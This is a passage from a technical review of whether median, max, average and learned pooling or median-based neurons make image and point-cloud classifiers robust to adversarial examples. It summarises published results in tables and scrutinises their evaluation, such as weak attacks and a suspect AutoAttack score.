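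MeanSparse appears to add about 2.5 points to the 59.6% that Wang and colleagues list for a plain Swin-L, but its CIFAR-10 results are a reason for caution. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the same network at 75.28% with MeanSparse and 73.71% without it under standard AutoAttack. An attack that computed its gradients using a smoother approximation of MeanSparse lowered the 75.28% to 73.10%, which eliminated the advantage.

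## Does median pooling help under adversarial training?

The fullest test of median pooling under adversarial training compared it with max and sum pooling on 3D shapes rather than photographs. Median pooling gave the highest accuracy on clean shapes but by far the lowest under attack.

### From filtering to pooling

A median filter returns a map the same size as its input, and each output value is the median of only nine neighbouring values. Pooling can instead reduce a whole channel to one number. Most image classifiers do this once, near the end. A ResNet-152, for example, averages each of its 2,048 final 7×7 maps and classifies the image from those averages.

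Pooling matters even more for point clouds. A point cloud is an unordered list of positions in space, such as a laser scanner produces. It has no grid to slide a window over, and a network should give the same answer whatever the order of the list. PointNet, a widely used design, passes each point's three coordinates through the same small network to produce 1,024 features. It then pools each feature over all the points, normally by taking the maximum, and classifies the shape from the resulting 1,024 numbers. In the plain form of PointNet, pooling is the only step that combines information from different points.

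An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can move every point slightly and so change every value that enters the pool. The median tolerates corruption in a minority of values, but that doesn't help when all of them can change, as with a 3×3 filter. Its worst-case bound is then no better than that of the maximum or the mean.

### The median against the maximum and the sum

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, used ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, and sampled 1,024 points from each object. Coordinates ranged from −1 to 1, and the attacker could change each coordinate by up to 0.05. They trained the networks against 7-step PGD and tested them against a 200-step version. The networks were PointNet, DeepSets and DSS. DeepSets and DSS are related to PointNet but also feed pooled information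 back into the features of each point.

| Pooling | PointNet: clean | PointNet: robust | DeepSets: clean | DeepSets: robust | DSS: clean | DSS: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 78.8% | 21.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 54.1% | 24.8% | 73.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 72.7% | 11.0% | 82.4% | 9.3% |

The order is the same for all three networks. With 2,468 test objects, the sampling error of each robust accuracy is below one point, and chance variation in training is unlikely to explain such large gaps in all three networks. Sun and colleagues had included the median because statisticians regard it as robust.

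### Why the median network stayed fragile

Sun and colleagues blame the attack used in training. Adversarial training works only if PGD finds damaging examples for the network to learn from. They ran PGD on PointNets trained without attacks, averaged the loss over 100 random starts, and found that it took many more steps to reach a high loss with median pooling than with the other two pooling methods. The seven steps used in training were therefore too few, and the median network learned from weak examples.

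The slow progress makes sense because each channel passes its gradient to a single point, and moving that point soon stops helping. Suppose 1,024 feature values are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so that neighbours are about 0.001 apart. If the point at the median rises by 0.01, it passes several others, and the median rises by only about 0.001. Raising the largest value by 0.01 would raise the maximum by the full 0.01. In a real attack many points move at once, which narrows the difference.

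The high clean accuracy also fits this explanation. Training against weak attacks is close to ordinary training, which usually gives better accuracy on clean data and worse accuracy under attack. However, the pattern did not hold on ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 scans of real objects, where the networks were trained against a one-step attack. There the median had lower clean accuracy than the maximum (68.4% versus 75.2%) and was still the least robust (8.2% versus 16.8%). Sun and colleagues consider these results less representative because even people could not recognise some of the clean scans.

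In their account, max pooling also sends its gradient to only one point per channel, so the other 1,023 points contribute nothing to learning in that channel. They say sum pooling spreads its gradient evenly but gives every point the same weight, which makes shapes harder to tell apart and lowers clean accuracy.

One experiment could show whether median pooling's lower robust accuracy comes from a weak training attack or from the median itself. The network would keep the exact median, but the training attack would follow the gradient of a soft median. If robust accuracy then rose to the level of max pooling, the weak attack would be the cause. Without this test, the loss curves make that explanation plausible but do not confirm it.

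Even a test with 200 attack steps may overstate how robust median pooling is. Sun and colleagues trained PointNets against a 20-step attack, then tested them with more and more steps. Accuracy usually levelled off after about 200 steps with the other pooling methods, but with median pooling it was still falling after 1,000.

### How other attacks change the ranking

A weaker test would have led to the opposite conclusion. Sun and colleagues also ran six other attacks on PointNet, with the same limit of 0.05. FGSM takes one step, while BIM and MIM take 200 small steps. MIM also adds momentum, so each step uses a running total of past gradients. The other three are black-box attacks limited to 2,000 queries or generations. SPSA and NES estimate a gradient from the network's scores, and the evolution attack mutates perturbations and keeps the best.

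| Pooling | FGSM | BIM | MIM | SPSA | NES | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 72.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 69.2% | 67.1% | 53.4% |
| Sum | 44.4% | 33.5% | 37.5% | 65.3% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| Median | 77.6% | 23.3% | 14.5% | 71.1% | 65.2% | 57.8% |

Of the study's nine pooling methods, median pooling did best under FGSM and worst under MIM. Since MIM fooled the median network on more than 85% of the objects, the 77.6% score under FGSM reflects how few adversarial examples FGSM can find in one step. The black-box scores are also suspect, because those attacks were much weaker than BIM and MIM against every kind of pooling.

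The difference between BIM and MIM probably comes from the median's sparse gradient. Both attacks take steps of 1/200 of the limit, so a point reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. BIM leaves a point where it is whenever no channel selects it, while MIM keeps moving a point that some channel selected earlier, because its past gradient still counts in full. The median's selection changes constantly, so MIM moves many more of the points that matter. Momentum made little difference to the maximum, which tends to keep selecting the same points.

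### Learning how to use the sorted values

The maximum, the sum and the median are all weighted sums of the sorted values. The maximum puts a weight of 1 on the first value and 0 on the rest, the median puts its weight in the middle, and the sum weights every value equally. FSPool, an earlier method that Sun and colleagues tested, learns the weights instead. For channel j it computes

gⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ x₍ᵢ₎ⱼ,

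where x₍ᵢ₎ⱼ is the i-th largest value in the channel. It could learn to be a median, or a trimmed mean, which averages the middle values and ignores both ends. SoftPool, another earlier method, sorts the points by each feature in turn and applies a small convolution to the top 32.

Sun and colleagues then designed their own version, DeepSym. About half of the values after a ReLU are zero, which makes their order unstable, so DeepSym first remixes the features with a linear layer. It then sorts the values in each channel and passes them through a five-layer network, shared across channels, that outputs a single number for each channel.

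| Pooling in PointNet | Clean | Robust | Weights in the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 815,336 |
| Gated attention | 75.1% | 23.2% | 1,865,962 |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% | 1,863,912 |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% | 355,328 |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% | 1,411,563 |

Extra parameters cannot explain the improvement, since SoftPool has fewer than half as many parameters as the median network and four times its robust accuracy. Gated attention, which learns how much each point should count, has the most parameters and does slightly worse than a plain sum. It must give a point the same weight in every channel, whereas with a sorted list a point can matter in one channel and not in another.

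The improvement is more likely to come from gradients than from a better worst-case bound or more information about the shape. With FSPool, every point receives some gradient, both when PGD looks for an adversarial example and when the network learns from it. Sorting never magnifies the largest change, but a weighted sum of the sorted values can multiply it by the sum of the absolute weights, and nothing keeps FSPool's weights small. The median's clean accuracy shows that it already had enough information about the shape.

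Training against a stronger attack improved robust accuracy much more for DeepSym and SoftPool than for max pooling. With 20 PGD steps in training, robust accuracy reached 47.0% for DeepSym, 40.5% for SoftPool and 18.5% for max pooling. DeepSym's extra layers raised the time to classify one object from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds.

### From a thousand values to nine

These results carry over only partly to a 3×3 filter in an image network. Nine values spread evenly between 0 and 1 are 0.125 apart, so an attack can raise the median value by 0.01 many times before another value becomes the median. The attack should therefore slow down much less than with 1,024 values. The filter also outputs a full feature map, and in the denoising block of Xie and colleagues, a skip connection lets PGD bypass the median. Xie and colleagues trained with 30 PGD steps rather than seven, and their median network did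 better than its controls under PGD.

The warning about weak attacks does apply here, because a network trained with few attack steps through a median may learn from poor adversarial examples, and a test with few steps may then miss the damage. Learning the weights of the sorted values would add only nine weights per channel in a 3×3 window, and training could produce a median, a mean or something in between. But much of DeepSym's advantage may come from repairing a gradient problem that is milder in small windows.

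### When the attacker controls only a minority of the values

Median pooling should do better when most of the values are clean, but even then it can perform poorly. In *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode*, Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021) added random outlier points to ModelNet40 objects, up to one for every two original points. They found that neither the mean nor the median removed the outliers' effect.

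Such outliers are too few to move the median arbitrarily far, but they can still move it a long way. If an object has 1,000 points and all 500 outliers produce high values in some channel, the median of the 1,500 values is the 75th percentile of the clean ones. Mukhaimar and colleagues did better with the mode. Their method divides the range of each feature into 70 bins and picks the bin with the most values. It kept about 70% accuracy with the maximum number of outliers, but was three percentage points less accurate than max pooling on clean objects. These outliers were random, though, and an attacker could aim for a chosen bin.

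In image networks, whether the corrupted values stay in the minority depends on how much of the image each value is computed from. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied adversarial patches, small areas where the attacker can change the pixels to any value. Each position in the last feature map of a ResNet-50 draws on a region 483 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole photograph. When they classified each position separately, a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph raised the share of positions classified wrongly from 59.9% to 84.4%. After average pooling, 99.9% of the final predictions were wrong, partly because the patch created a few extremely large values that dominated the average.

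Their remedy was to limit each position in the feature map to a small region of the image. A patch p pixels wide can then affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ positions in each direction, where r is the width of the region, s is the distance between neighbouring regions, and the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, that is six positions in each direction, or 36 of the 676 in a 26×26 map, so a median over the whole map would barely change. Xiang and colleagues instead searched for the most suspicious area of the map and masked it, which guaranteed correct answers on 26.0% of ImageNet photographs for patches covering 2% of the pixels. Accuracy on clean images was only 54.6%, because the small regions give the network less context.

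*MedBN* (2024) uses the median in a similar situation, where an attacker controls some of the images in a test batch. It replaces the mean with the median in the batch normalisation statistics, and proves that the median stays bounded if fewer than half of the values are malicious.

### Averages and maxima in image networks

Work on pooling in image networks has mostly compared the average with the maximum. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, asked how the final pooling step interacts with the size of the map before it. Suppose a perturbation changes the n values in a map by independent random amounts between a and b, with a mean of zero. The probability that the average changes by γ or more is then at most

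2 exp(−2nγ²/(b − a)²).

For b − a = 1 and γ = 0.25, the bound is 27% for a 4×4 map and less than 0.1% for an 8×8 map. Larger maps should therefore make average pooling more stable.

Their corresponding bound for max pooling grows with the size of the map, but it is uninformative because, for any map with at least four positions, it is below 1 only for changes larger than b − a, which are impossible. The argument for the average also has a gap, because it assumes the changes are independent and an attacker has no reason to make them so. If the argument held, it would also favour the median, whose random error shrinks with n at the same rate as the mean's.

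The experiments are more persuasive. Xu, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the final feature map of a ResNet-18 by using smaller strides in earlier layers, then trained the network adversarially on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Last map | Average: clean | Average: robust | Maximum: clean | Maximum: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 78.53% | 49.05% | 79.36% | 47.30% |
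| 4×4 (standard) | 82.56% | 53.50% | 81.49% | 53.29% |
| 8×8 | 84.13% | 55.37% | 81.12% | 52.87% |
| 16×16 | 82.65% | 54.96% | 78.59% | 50.17% |

Average and max pooling perform almost equally at the standard size, but average pooling leads by nearly five points at 16×16. Average pooling stops improving beyond 8×8, probably because later layers then cover too little of the image. Increasing the size from 4×4 to 8×8 with average pooling also added 1.1 to 1.7 points under AutoAttack for several standard training methods, and the gains were statistically significant over five runs for all but one of the methods tested. On ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes at 128×128 pixels, a ResNet-18 reached 47.13% with average pooling and 41.15% with max pooling.

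Results for a small vision transformer were less consistent. With max pooling, halving the patch size, which enlarges the map, lowered robust accuracy from 33.03% to 31.95%, but enlarging the input image instead raised it to 34.03%. With average pooling, both changes raised robust accuracy.

Other studies also support averaging. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) trained 20 networks of each type and found those with average pooling more robust than those with max pooling or strided convolutions, at nearly equal clean accuracy. For random Gaussian noise, *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that averaging k values divides the noise variance by k, while the maximum is biased upwards. Matoba and colleagues found an advantage for max pooling on CIFAR-10, but it was over strided convolutions and appeared only under FGSM.

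Little of this work covers the median. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compares six ways of pooling in transformers, including the average, the maximum and attention, but not the median, and it too attacks only with FGSM. *Anisotropic Pooling for LUT-realizable CNN Image Restoration* (2025) uses a soft median to keep outlying predictions from distorting a restored image, but it studies restoration rather than attacks. The point-cloud results remain the most direct evidence on median pooling under adversarial training. They agree with the image results that averaging is more robust than taking the maximum, if sum pooling is counted as averaging, because a sum over a fixed number of points is an average multiplied by a constant.

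### A maximum filter in the first layer

*First line of defense* reports that max pooling gives robustness without adversarial training. It replaces the 16 filters of size 3×3 in the first layer of a ResNet-20 with 256 filters of size 15×15, followed by 5×5 max pooling. The pooling window moves one position at a time, so it filters the feature map without shrinking it.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 1/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.41% to 55.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.26% to 83.09%. Adding the maximum alone raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 27.22% to 45.37%. The larger filters alone had about the same effect, and all three changes together raised it to 59.93%.

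The limit of 1/255 is a single grey level, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. At that limit, 40-step PGD also did no better than single-step FGSM against the modified network, which kept 59.98% accuracy under PGD and 59.56% under FGSM. This is a warning sign, because PGD can adjust the perturbation at each step and should normally find more adversarial examples than FGSM. On the unmodified network, PGD was much stronger, reducing accuracy to 27.03% compared with 42.86% under FGSM.

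Further tests in the longer version of *First line of defense* partly answer this worry but show how quickly the protection fades:

| Limit | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.00% | 60.23% | 55.23% |
| 2/255 | 40.18% | 36.79% | 27.12% |
| 4/255 | 21.83% | 11.02% | 2.97% |
| 8/255 | 12.35% | 0.85% | 0.00% |

At 2/255 and above, PGD is the stronger attack, as expected, so the gradients are still useful to an attacker. However, AutoAttack finds many adversarial examples that PGD misses, and at 8/255 accuracy under AutoAttack is zero. Most of the adversarially trained ResNet-18s of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, which are larger networks, still classified about half of their images correctly under AutoAttack at that limit.

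On ImageNet, the new layer was not enough by itself. A ResNet-50 that combined it with one-step adversarial training reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, again at a perturbation limit of only 1/255.

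## Can a median replace the weighted sum inside a convolution?

Median filters and median pooling leave the convolutions around them unchanged. In *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025) instead changed the convolution itself, replacing each neuron's weighted sum with a scaled median to make a trained network more robust without altering its weights. In a deep network they partly succeeded by mixing the median with the ordinary sum, in proportions learned for each layer. Retraining the weights as well brought larger gains, though the first AutoAttack score published for that result was too high.

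### From a sum to a median

A neuron multiplies each of its D inputs x_d by a weight a_d and adds up the products p_d = a_d·x_d. In a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels, D is 576. The sum equals D times the mean of the products, and the mean is the number t that minimises

Σ (p_d − t)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ (t − p_d) = 0, so the output z = D·t is the ordinary sum.

Hou and colleagues replace the squares with absolute values and minimise

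Σ |p_d − t|.

Statisticians call this least absolute deviation. Each term has slope +1 when t is above p_d and −1 when t is below it, so the total slope is the number of products below t minus the number above. The slope changes sign at the median, so the median minimises the sum, and the neuron's output becomes D times the median of its products.

Here is a neuron with five inputs:

| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
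|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −4 | 5 |
| Product | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The sum is 15, and five times the median is also 15. If an attacker changes the first input from 2 to 100, the first product becomes 50. The sum rises to 64, but the median rises only to 4, which gives an output of 20.

The median neuron does worse than the sum when the attacker changes every input a little. If each input can move by 0.1, moving them all in the most damaging direction raises the sum by 0.1 times the total size of the weights, or 0.55. It also raises the third product from 3 to 3.2. This is still the median, and the median neuron multiplies it by D, so its output rises by 1. Because the median neuron depends on one weight at a time, its worst case under an ℓ∞ limit depends on the largest weight, while the sum's depends on the average size of the weights.

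In one of the paper's experiments, on MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network with a single layer of ordinary neurons scored 12.0% and the median version scored 14.0%. At a limit of 0.3, the ordinary network scored 0% and the median version 10.3%, but a network that gives every image the same answer also scores about 10%. Hou and colleagues found larger benefits under ℓ0 and ℓ2 limits, where an attacker cannot change every pixel by much.

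### Approximating the median by reweighting

Hou and colleagues approximate the median with a few weighted averages instead of sorting the products. The method relies on an inequality for positive numbers r and r₀,

r ≤ r²/(2r₀) + r₀/2,

which follows from (r − r₀)² ≥ 0. The two sides are equal when r = r₀. Take r as the distance |p_d − t| and r₀ as the same distance measured from the current estimate. The right-hand side is then a sum of weighted squares that is never below the sum of absolute values and touches it at the current estimate. Minimising these squares gives the next estimate:

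t_new = Σ w_d p_d / Σ w_d, with w_d = 1/|p_d − t_old|.

No step can increase the sum of absolute deviations. The first estimate is the ordinary mean, and the code adds 0.001 to each distance to avoid dividing by zero. As with the soft medians described earlier, every product keeps some weight, so gradients can reach all of them.

The next table follows the five-input neuron through three steps, with different values for the first product.

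| Output | First product 1 | First product 50 | First product 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 15 | 64 | 5,014 |
| After one step | 15 | 31.6 | 1,487 |
| After two steps | 15 | 23.0 | 402 |
| After three steps | 15 | 22.0 | 115 |
| Exact median × 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Hou and colleagues use influence functions to compare the two kinds of neuron. For a contaminating product of value Δ, the influence on the sum is D(Δ − mean), which grows without limit. For one step of reweighting they derive

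D · w(Δ) · (Δ − t) / Σ w_d, with w(Δ) = 1/|Δ − mean|.

When Δ is far away, w(Δ) · (Δ − t) is close to 1 or −1, so the influence levels off.

However, the proof holds the weights of the clean products fixed, whereas in the real calculation they depend on the mean, which the outlier moves. That is why the outputs in the last column of the table are so large. The bound holds for the exact median, but after any fixed number of steps a sufficiently extreme product can move the output by any amount. This matters less in a wide layer, because with 576 products a single step already reduces the effect of one huge outlier by a factor of more than 500.

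The method also uses a lot of memory. An ordinary convolution can add each product to a running total and discard it, whereas reweighting needs every product again at each step. A 3×3 layer with 64 channels in and out, on a 32×32 map, computes about 38 million products per image, which take up about 150 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. For some of their experiments, Hou and colleagues cut the width of their ResNets to an eighth to save computation.

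### Why the products are a poor fit for a median

Least absolute deviation suits repeated measurements of one quantity, where a value far from the rest is probably a mistake. A neuron's products measure different things, so one large product among many small ones may be exactly the evidence the neuron is meant to detect.

The vertical-edge kernel from earlier, with columns (−1, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1), is an extreme case. On a window whose first two columns are all 10s and whose third is all 200s, the weighted sum is 760, a strong response to the edge. But the median of the nine products is zero, because three are negative, three are zero and three are positive. The median is also zero for any other window without negative values, so the median version of this edge detector outputs zero at every edge in a photograph.

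Zeros are a problem for other kernels too, because every convolution after the first in a standard ResNet receives values that have passed through a ReLU. If more than half of a neuron's inputs are zero, the median product is zero whatever the other inputs are. If 40% are zero, the median is zero unless more than five-sixths of the remaining products have the same sign. Training tends to give a neuron weights of both signs, so such a large majority should be uncommon.

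Hou and colleagues say only that the median retains less information than the mean, and suggest that estimation errors accumulate from layer to layer. Each layer was trained on the exact sums from the layer before, so an error in one layer gives the next a wrong input. As a rough illustration, if each layer preserved 90% of what the next one needs, 73% would remain after three layers but only 17% after 17. Skip connections should slow the loss in a ResNet, but it can still occur at each of the network's 17 successive convolutions.

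### Tuning nothing, the mixture or everything

To limit the damage, Hou and colleagues mix the two outputs:

λ · (sum) + (1 − λ) · (approximate median × D).

With λ = 1 the layer is an ordinary convolution. They tried three regimes. In the first, the trained weights stay fixed and every layer has the same hand-chosen λ. In the second, the weights stay fixed and training adjusts a separate λ for each layer. In the third, training adjusts both the weights and the per-layer λ values.

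They first tried all three on a three-layer network without convolutions, using MNIST, FGSM attacks and one reweighting step:

| Network | Clean | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, λ = 1 | 90.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Nothing tuned, λ = 0.9 | 90.8% | 17.9% | 2.3% |
| Nothing tuned, λ = 0.6 | 88.1% | 49.0% | 12.4% |
| Nothing tuned, λ = 0 | 18.8% | 16.4% | 9.4% |
| Only λ tuned | 81.5% | 61.2% | 20.1% |
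| Everything tuned | 86.1% | 75.8% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary neurons, adversarial training | 76.4% | 57.6% | 9.1% |

With λ = 0.9 and four reweighting steps instead of one, accuracy at the 0.1 limit rose to 61.1%. But at λ = 0.9 the next layer still receives nine-tenths of the ordinary sum, including nine-tenths of whatever the perturbation added. The remaining tenth seems unlikely to undo so much damage. The gains more likely came from the reweighting giving FGSM a misleading gradient for its one step.

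When Hou and colleagues tuned λ with larger perturbations, it fell in all three layers, from 0.955, 0.706 and 0.722 without perturbations to 0.459, 0.033 and 0.131 at a limit of 0.3. The first layer always kept the most of the sum, and it kept 92.5% when training could also change the weights. It probably kept the most because about four-fifths of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. If the network receives them as zeros, the exact median product in the first layer is zero for every clean digit.

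The deeper test used the narrow ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under PGD:

| Setting | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.0, nothing tuned | 67.89% | 41.46% | 16.99% | 3.17% |
| λ = 0.9, nothing tuned | 59.23% | 40.03% | 23.05% | 8.71% |
| λ = 0.8, nothing tuned | 40.79% | 28.32% | 20.27% | 13.70% |
| λ = 0.5, nothing tuned | 15.99% | 12.51% | 11.42% | 11.07% |
| λ = 0.4, nothing tuned | 10.03% | 10.02% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
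| Only λ tuned | 69.08% | 44.09% | 24.94% | 12.63% |
| Everything tuned | 71.79% | 50.89% | 39.58% | 30.03% |

Without tuning, a λ of 0.9 lowers accuracy by 8.7 points on clean images and by 1.4 points at the usual limit of 8/255, but raises it by six points at 16/255. At λ = 0.4 the network performs at chance, whereas the three-layer network had a clean accuracy of 78.8% at the same λ. The apparent gains at 32/255 mean little, because the 8.71% accuracy is below the 10% that a network would score by giving every image the same label.

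Tuning only λ recovers the lost accuracy and adds 2.6 points at 8/255. Tuning everything adds 9.4 points. The network must already have had adversarial training, since an ordinary network would score close to zero at 8/255. Tuning everything gave it more adversarial training, but the table has no row for the same extra training with λ fixed at 1. Hou and colleagues made that comparison on LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network, and the median version stayed ahead throughout ten rounds of adversarial fine-tuning.

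They also measured how far an attack moved the values inside LeNet. With perturbations on MNIST limited to 0.3, the largest change after the fourth layer was 3.34 with ordinary sums and 0.57 with medians. Xie and colleagues had warned against comparing raw distances like these between networks. A layer that returns values close to zero will show small changes whether or not it is robust.

### The AutoAttack score

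*Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024), a preprint, reported 57.23% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 64.60% under AutoAttack for the full-width ResNet-18 with everything tuned. The AutoAttack figure should be no higher than the PGD figure, because AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four of its attacks fail, and two of the four are improved versions of PGD.

The most likely explanation for the gap between the two numbers is that AutoAttack was not working properly against this kind of layer. Both numbers could be right, because AutoAttack does not include the exact PGD run that Hou and colleagues used. But then plain PGD must have succeeded, and all four AutoAttack attacks failed, on at least 7.4% of the whole test set. Each of those PGD successes is a real error by the network, so its robust accuracy could not have been above 57.23%. Even with only 1,000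 test images, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, which is too small to explain the gap. The preprint also showed the same reversal on narrow ResNets, which makes a typing error unlikely.

The published paper reports 80.43% accuracy on clean images. It keeps accuracy under PGD at 57.23% but lowers the AutoAttack figure to 52.60%, so AutoAttack is now the stronger attack, as expected. The paper also tests SPSA, a black-box attack, which leaves accuracy at 67.56%. This is mildly reassuring, because SPSA should have reduced accuracy more than PGD if the true gradients had been useless. DeepFool reduces accuracy to 36.50%, but it also leaves accuracy far lower than AutoAttack does on all eight comparison networks. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and probably did not keep to the same limit on perturbation size.

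The network keeps 64.07% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), another strong gradient method, almost seven points more than under PGD. No other network in the comparison does more than four points better under C&W than under PGD. Some gradient attacks evidently still work poorly against the reweighted layers.

The network scores 52.60% under AutoAttack, 10.5 points higher than the paper's standard adversarially trained ResNet-18. But that baseline is weak. It scored 44.35% under PGD, while the ordinary ResNet-18 that Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained reached 53.50% under 20-step PGD at the same limit. Against their network, the median version's lead under PGD would shrink from 12.9 points to 3.7. Overfitting accounts for some of the baseline's weakness. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, a follow-up from the same group, Hou, Gao and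 colleagues (2025) found that standard adversarial training peaked at 48.01% on the test images and fell to 44.90% by the end of training.

### The same idea in graphs and transformers

The group had already found limits to estimators based on absolute values in graph neural networks. In these networks, each node, such as a paper in a citation graph, combines the features of its neighbours, and an attacker adds or removes links. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared existing defences under adaptive attacks and found that three did clearly better than the rest. All three were versions of the same estimator, based on absolute values, and one was a soft median. As the number of altered links grew, all three did worse than a simple network that ignored the links.

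Their explanation is bias. Under an absolute-value penalty, a distant outlier pulls on the estimate no harder than a near one, but it does still pull. In the five-input neuron, one corrupted product moved the median from 3 to 4, and a second on the same side would move it further. An attacker has every reason to put all the outliers on one side. Hou and colleagues therefore use a capped penalty,

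ρ(r) = r − r²/(2γ) for r below γ, and γ/2 above it.

The corresponding weight is proportional to 1/r − 1/γ and falls to zero at distance γ, so values at least that far away have no influence.

Such estimators suit attention more naturally than convolution, because a transformer's attention layer already estimates a typical value by outputting a weighted average of vectors, one for each word or image patch. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaced this average with a robust version in trained models, using three reweighting steps and no retraining. When an attack called TextFooler swapped words for synonyms, the unmodified language model BERT kept 19.7% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic. The absolute-value penalty, which is the version closest to a median, had the smallest effect, raising accuracy to 23.8%, while the capped penalty raised it to 39.2%.

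Their image result is more surprising. Without adversarial training, a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.26% to 33.40%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.34 points. The image tests used only FGSM and PGD. A capped penalty gives distant patches a weight of exactly zero, which blocks their gradient in that layer and could by itself make PGD fail. Given the earlier 64.60% result, this score needs testing against a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

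### Moving the absolute values to the input

The dictionary follow-up returns to convolutions but applies the absolute values to the error in rebuilding a layer's input. Each layer searches for an output z from which a transposed convolution, the reverse of the usual operation, can rebuild the input x. An added penalty keeps most of z at zero. Earlier layers of this type squared the rebuilding error. Hou and colleagues combine squared and absolute errors, in proportions learned for each layer. The layer can then treat a few input values as outliers and not rebuild them accurately, but a single strong feature can still dominate the output, whereas a median of products would suppress it.

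The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 cover three methods of adversarial training. PORT and HAT are stronger than the standard one.

| Training and layers | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary convolutions | 80.90% | 44.35% | 42.14% |
| Standard, squares only | 83.28% | 45.64% | 43.70% |
| Standard, squares and absolute values | 83.57% | 53.22% | 52.90% |
| PORT, ordinary convolutions | 84.59% | 58.62% | 55.14% |
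| PORT, squares only | 82.35% | 56.40% | 54.00% |
| PORT, squares and absolute values | 82.76% | 59.00% | 56.30% |
| HAT, ordinary convolutions | 85.95% | 56.29% | 53.16% |
| HAT, squares only | 86.42% | 57.79% | 54.30% |
| HAT, squares and absolute values | 86.84% | 62.48% | 59.07% |

With standard training, the new layers match the median network under AutoAttack and are three points more accurate on clean images. Comparing them with the squares-only layers isolates the effect of the absolute values, because both networks have essentially the same parameters. The absolute values add 9.2 points under AutoAttack with standard training, 4.8 with HAT and 2.3 with PORT. With PORT, the new layers beat ordinary convolutions by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack and are 1.8 points less accurate on clean images.

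These measurements look more plausible than those for the median of products. Accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD in every row, and at 32/255 AutoAttack reduces the PORT and HAT versions to about 2%, as expected for such large perturbations. The C&W results are again anomalous, with standard training leaving 60.80% accuracy under C&W and 53.22% under PGD.

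## Does the benefit survive an attacker who knows about the median?

An attacker who knows about the median can design the attack around it, for instance by replacing it with a smoother operation when computing gradients. The odd AutoAttack and C&W scores of the reweighted networks suggest that standard attacks can work poorly against medians unless adapted. Most adaptive tests so far cover medians at the ends of a network, used either to filter the input image or to combine several predictions. In both places, adaptive attacks removed most of the apparent benefit.

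### Median filters on the input image

Besides the 2×2 ImageNet test described earlier, Xu and colleagues tested a 3×3 filter and other datasets, again with attackers who did not know about the filter. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering, on 100 images per attack. FGSM, BIM (the basic iterative method) and DeepFool are designed to cause any misclassification, while the other attacks are designed to produce a particular wrong class.

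| Attack | Type | CIFAR-10, 2×2 filter | ImageNet, 3×3 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 15% → 38% | 1% → 33% |
| BIM | ℓ∞ | 8% → 56% | 0% → 41% |
| C&W | ℓ∞ | 0% → 84% | 0% → 73% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 2% → 83% | 11% → 66% |
| C&W | ℓ2 | 0% → 87% | 10% → 77% |
| C&W | ℓ0 | 0% → 88% | 0% → 81% |
| JSMA | ℓ0 | 0% → 84% | Not tested |
| No attack | | 94.8% → 89.3% | 69.7% → 62.1% |

The filter works well on the sparse ℓ0 examples, as expected from its guarantee, but it does almost as well on the ℓ2 examples, which change most pixels on CIFAR-10. It is weakest against FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because these two attacks make larger changes, but that can't be the whole reason, because on CIFAR-10 BIM's changes were smaller than the ℓ∞ C&W attack's in both ℓ∞ size (0.008 against 0.012) and ℓ2 length (0.368 against 0.446).

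The settings of the attack matter a great deal, even when the attacker has never heard of the filter. In a short note, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, ran the C&W attacks with almost all their default settings. In the longer paper, they adjusted the attacks to make the network confident in its wrong answer. Both papers used very similar networks for MNIST, so we can compare accuracy after the same 2×2 filter:

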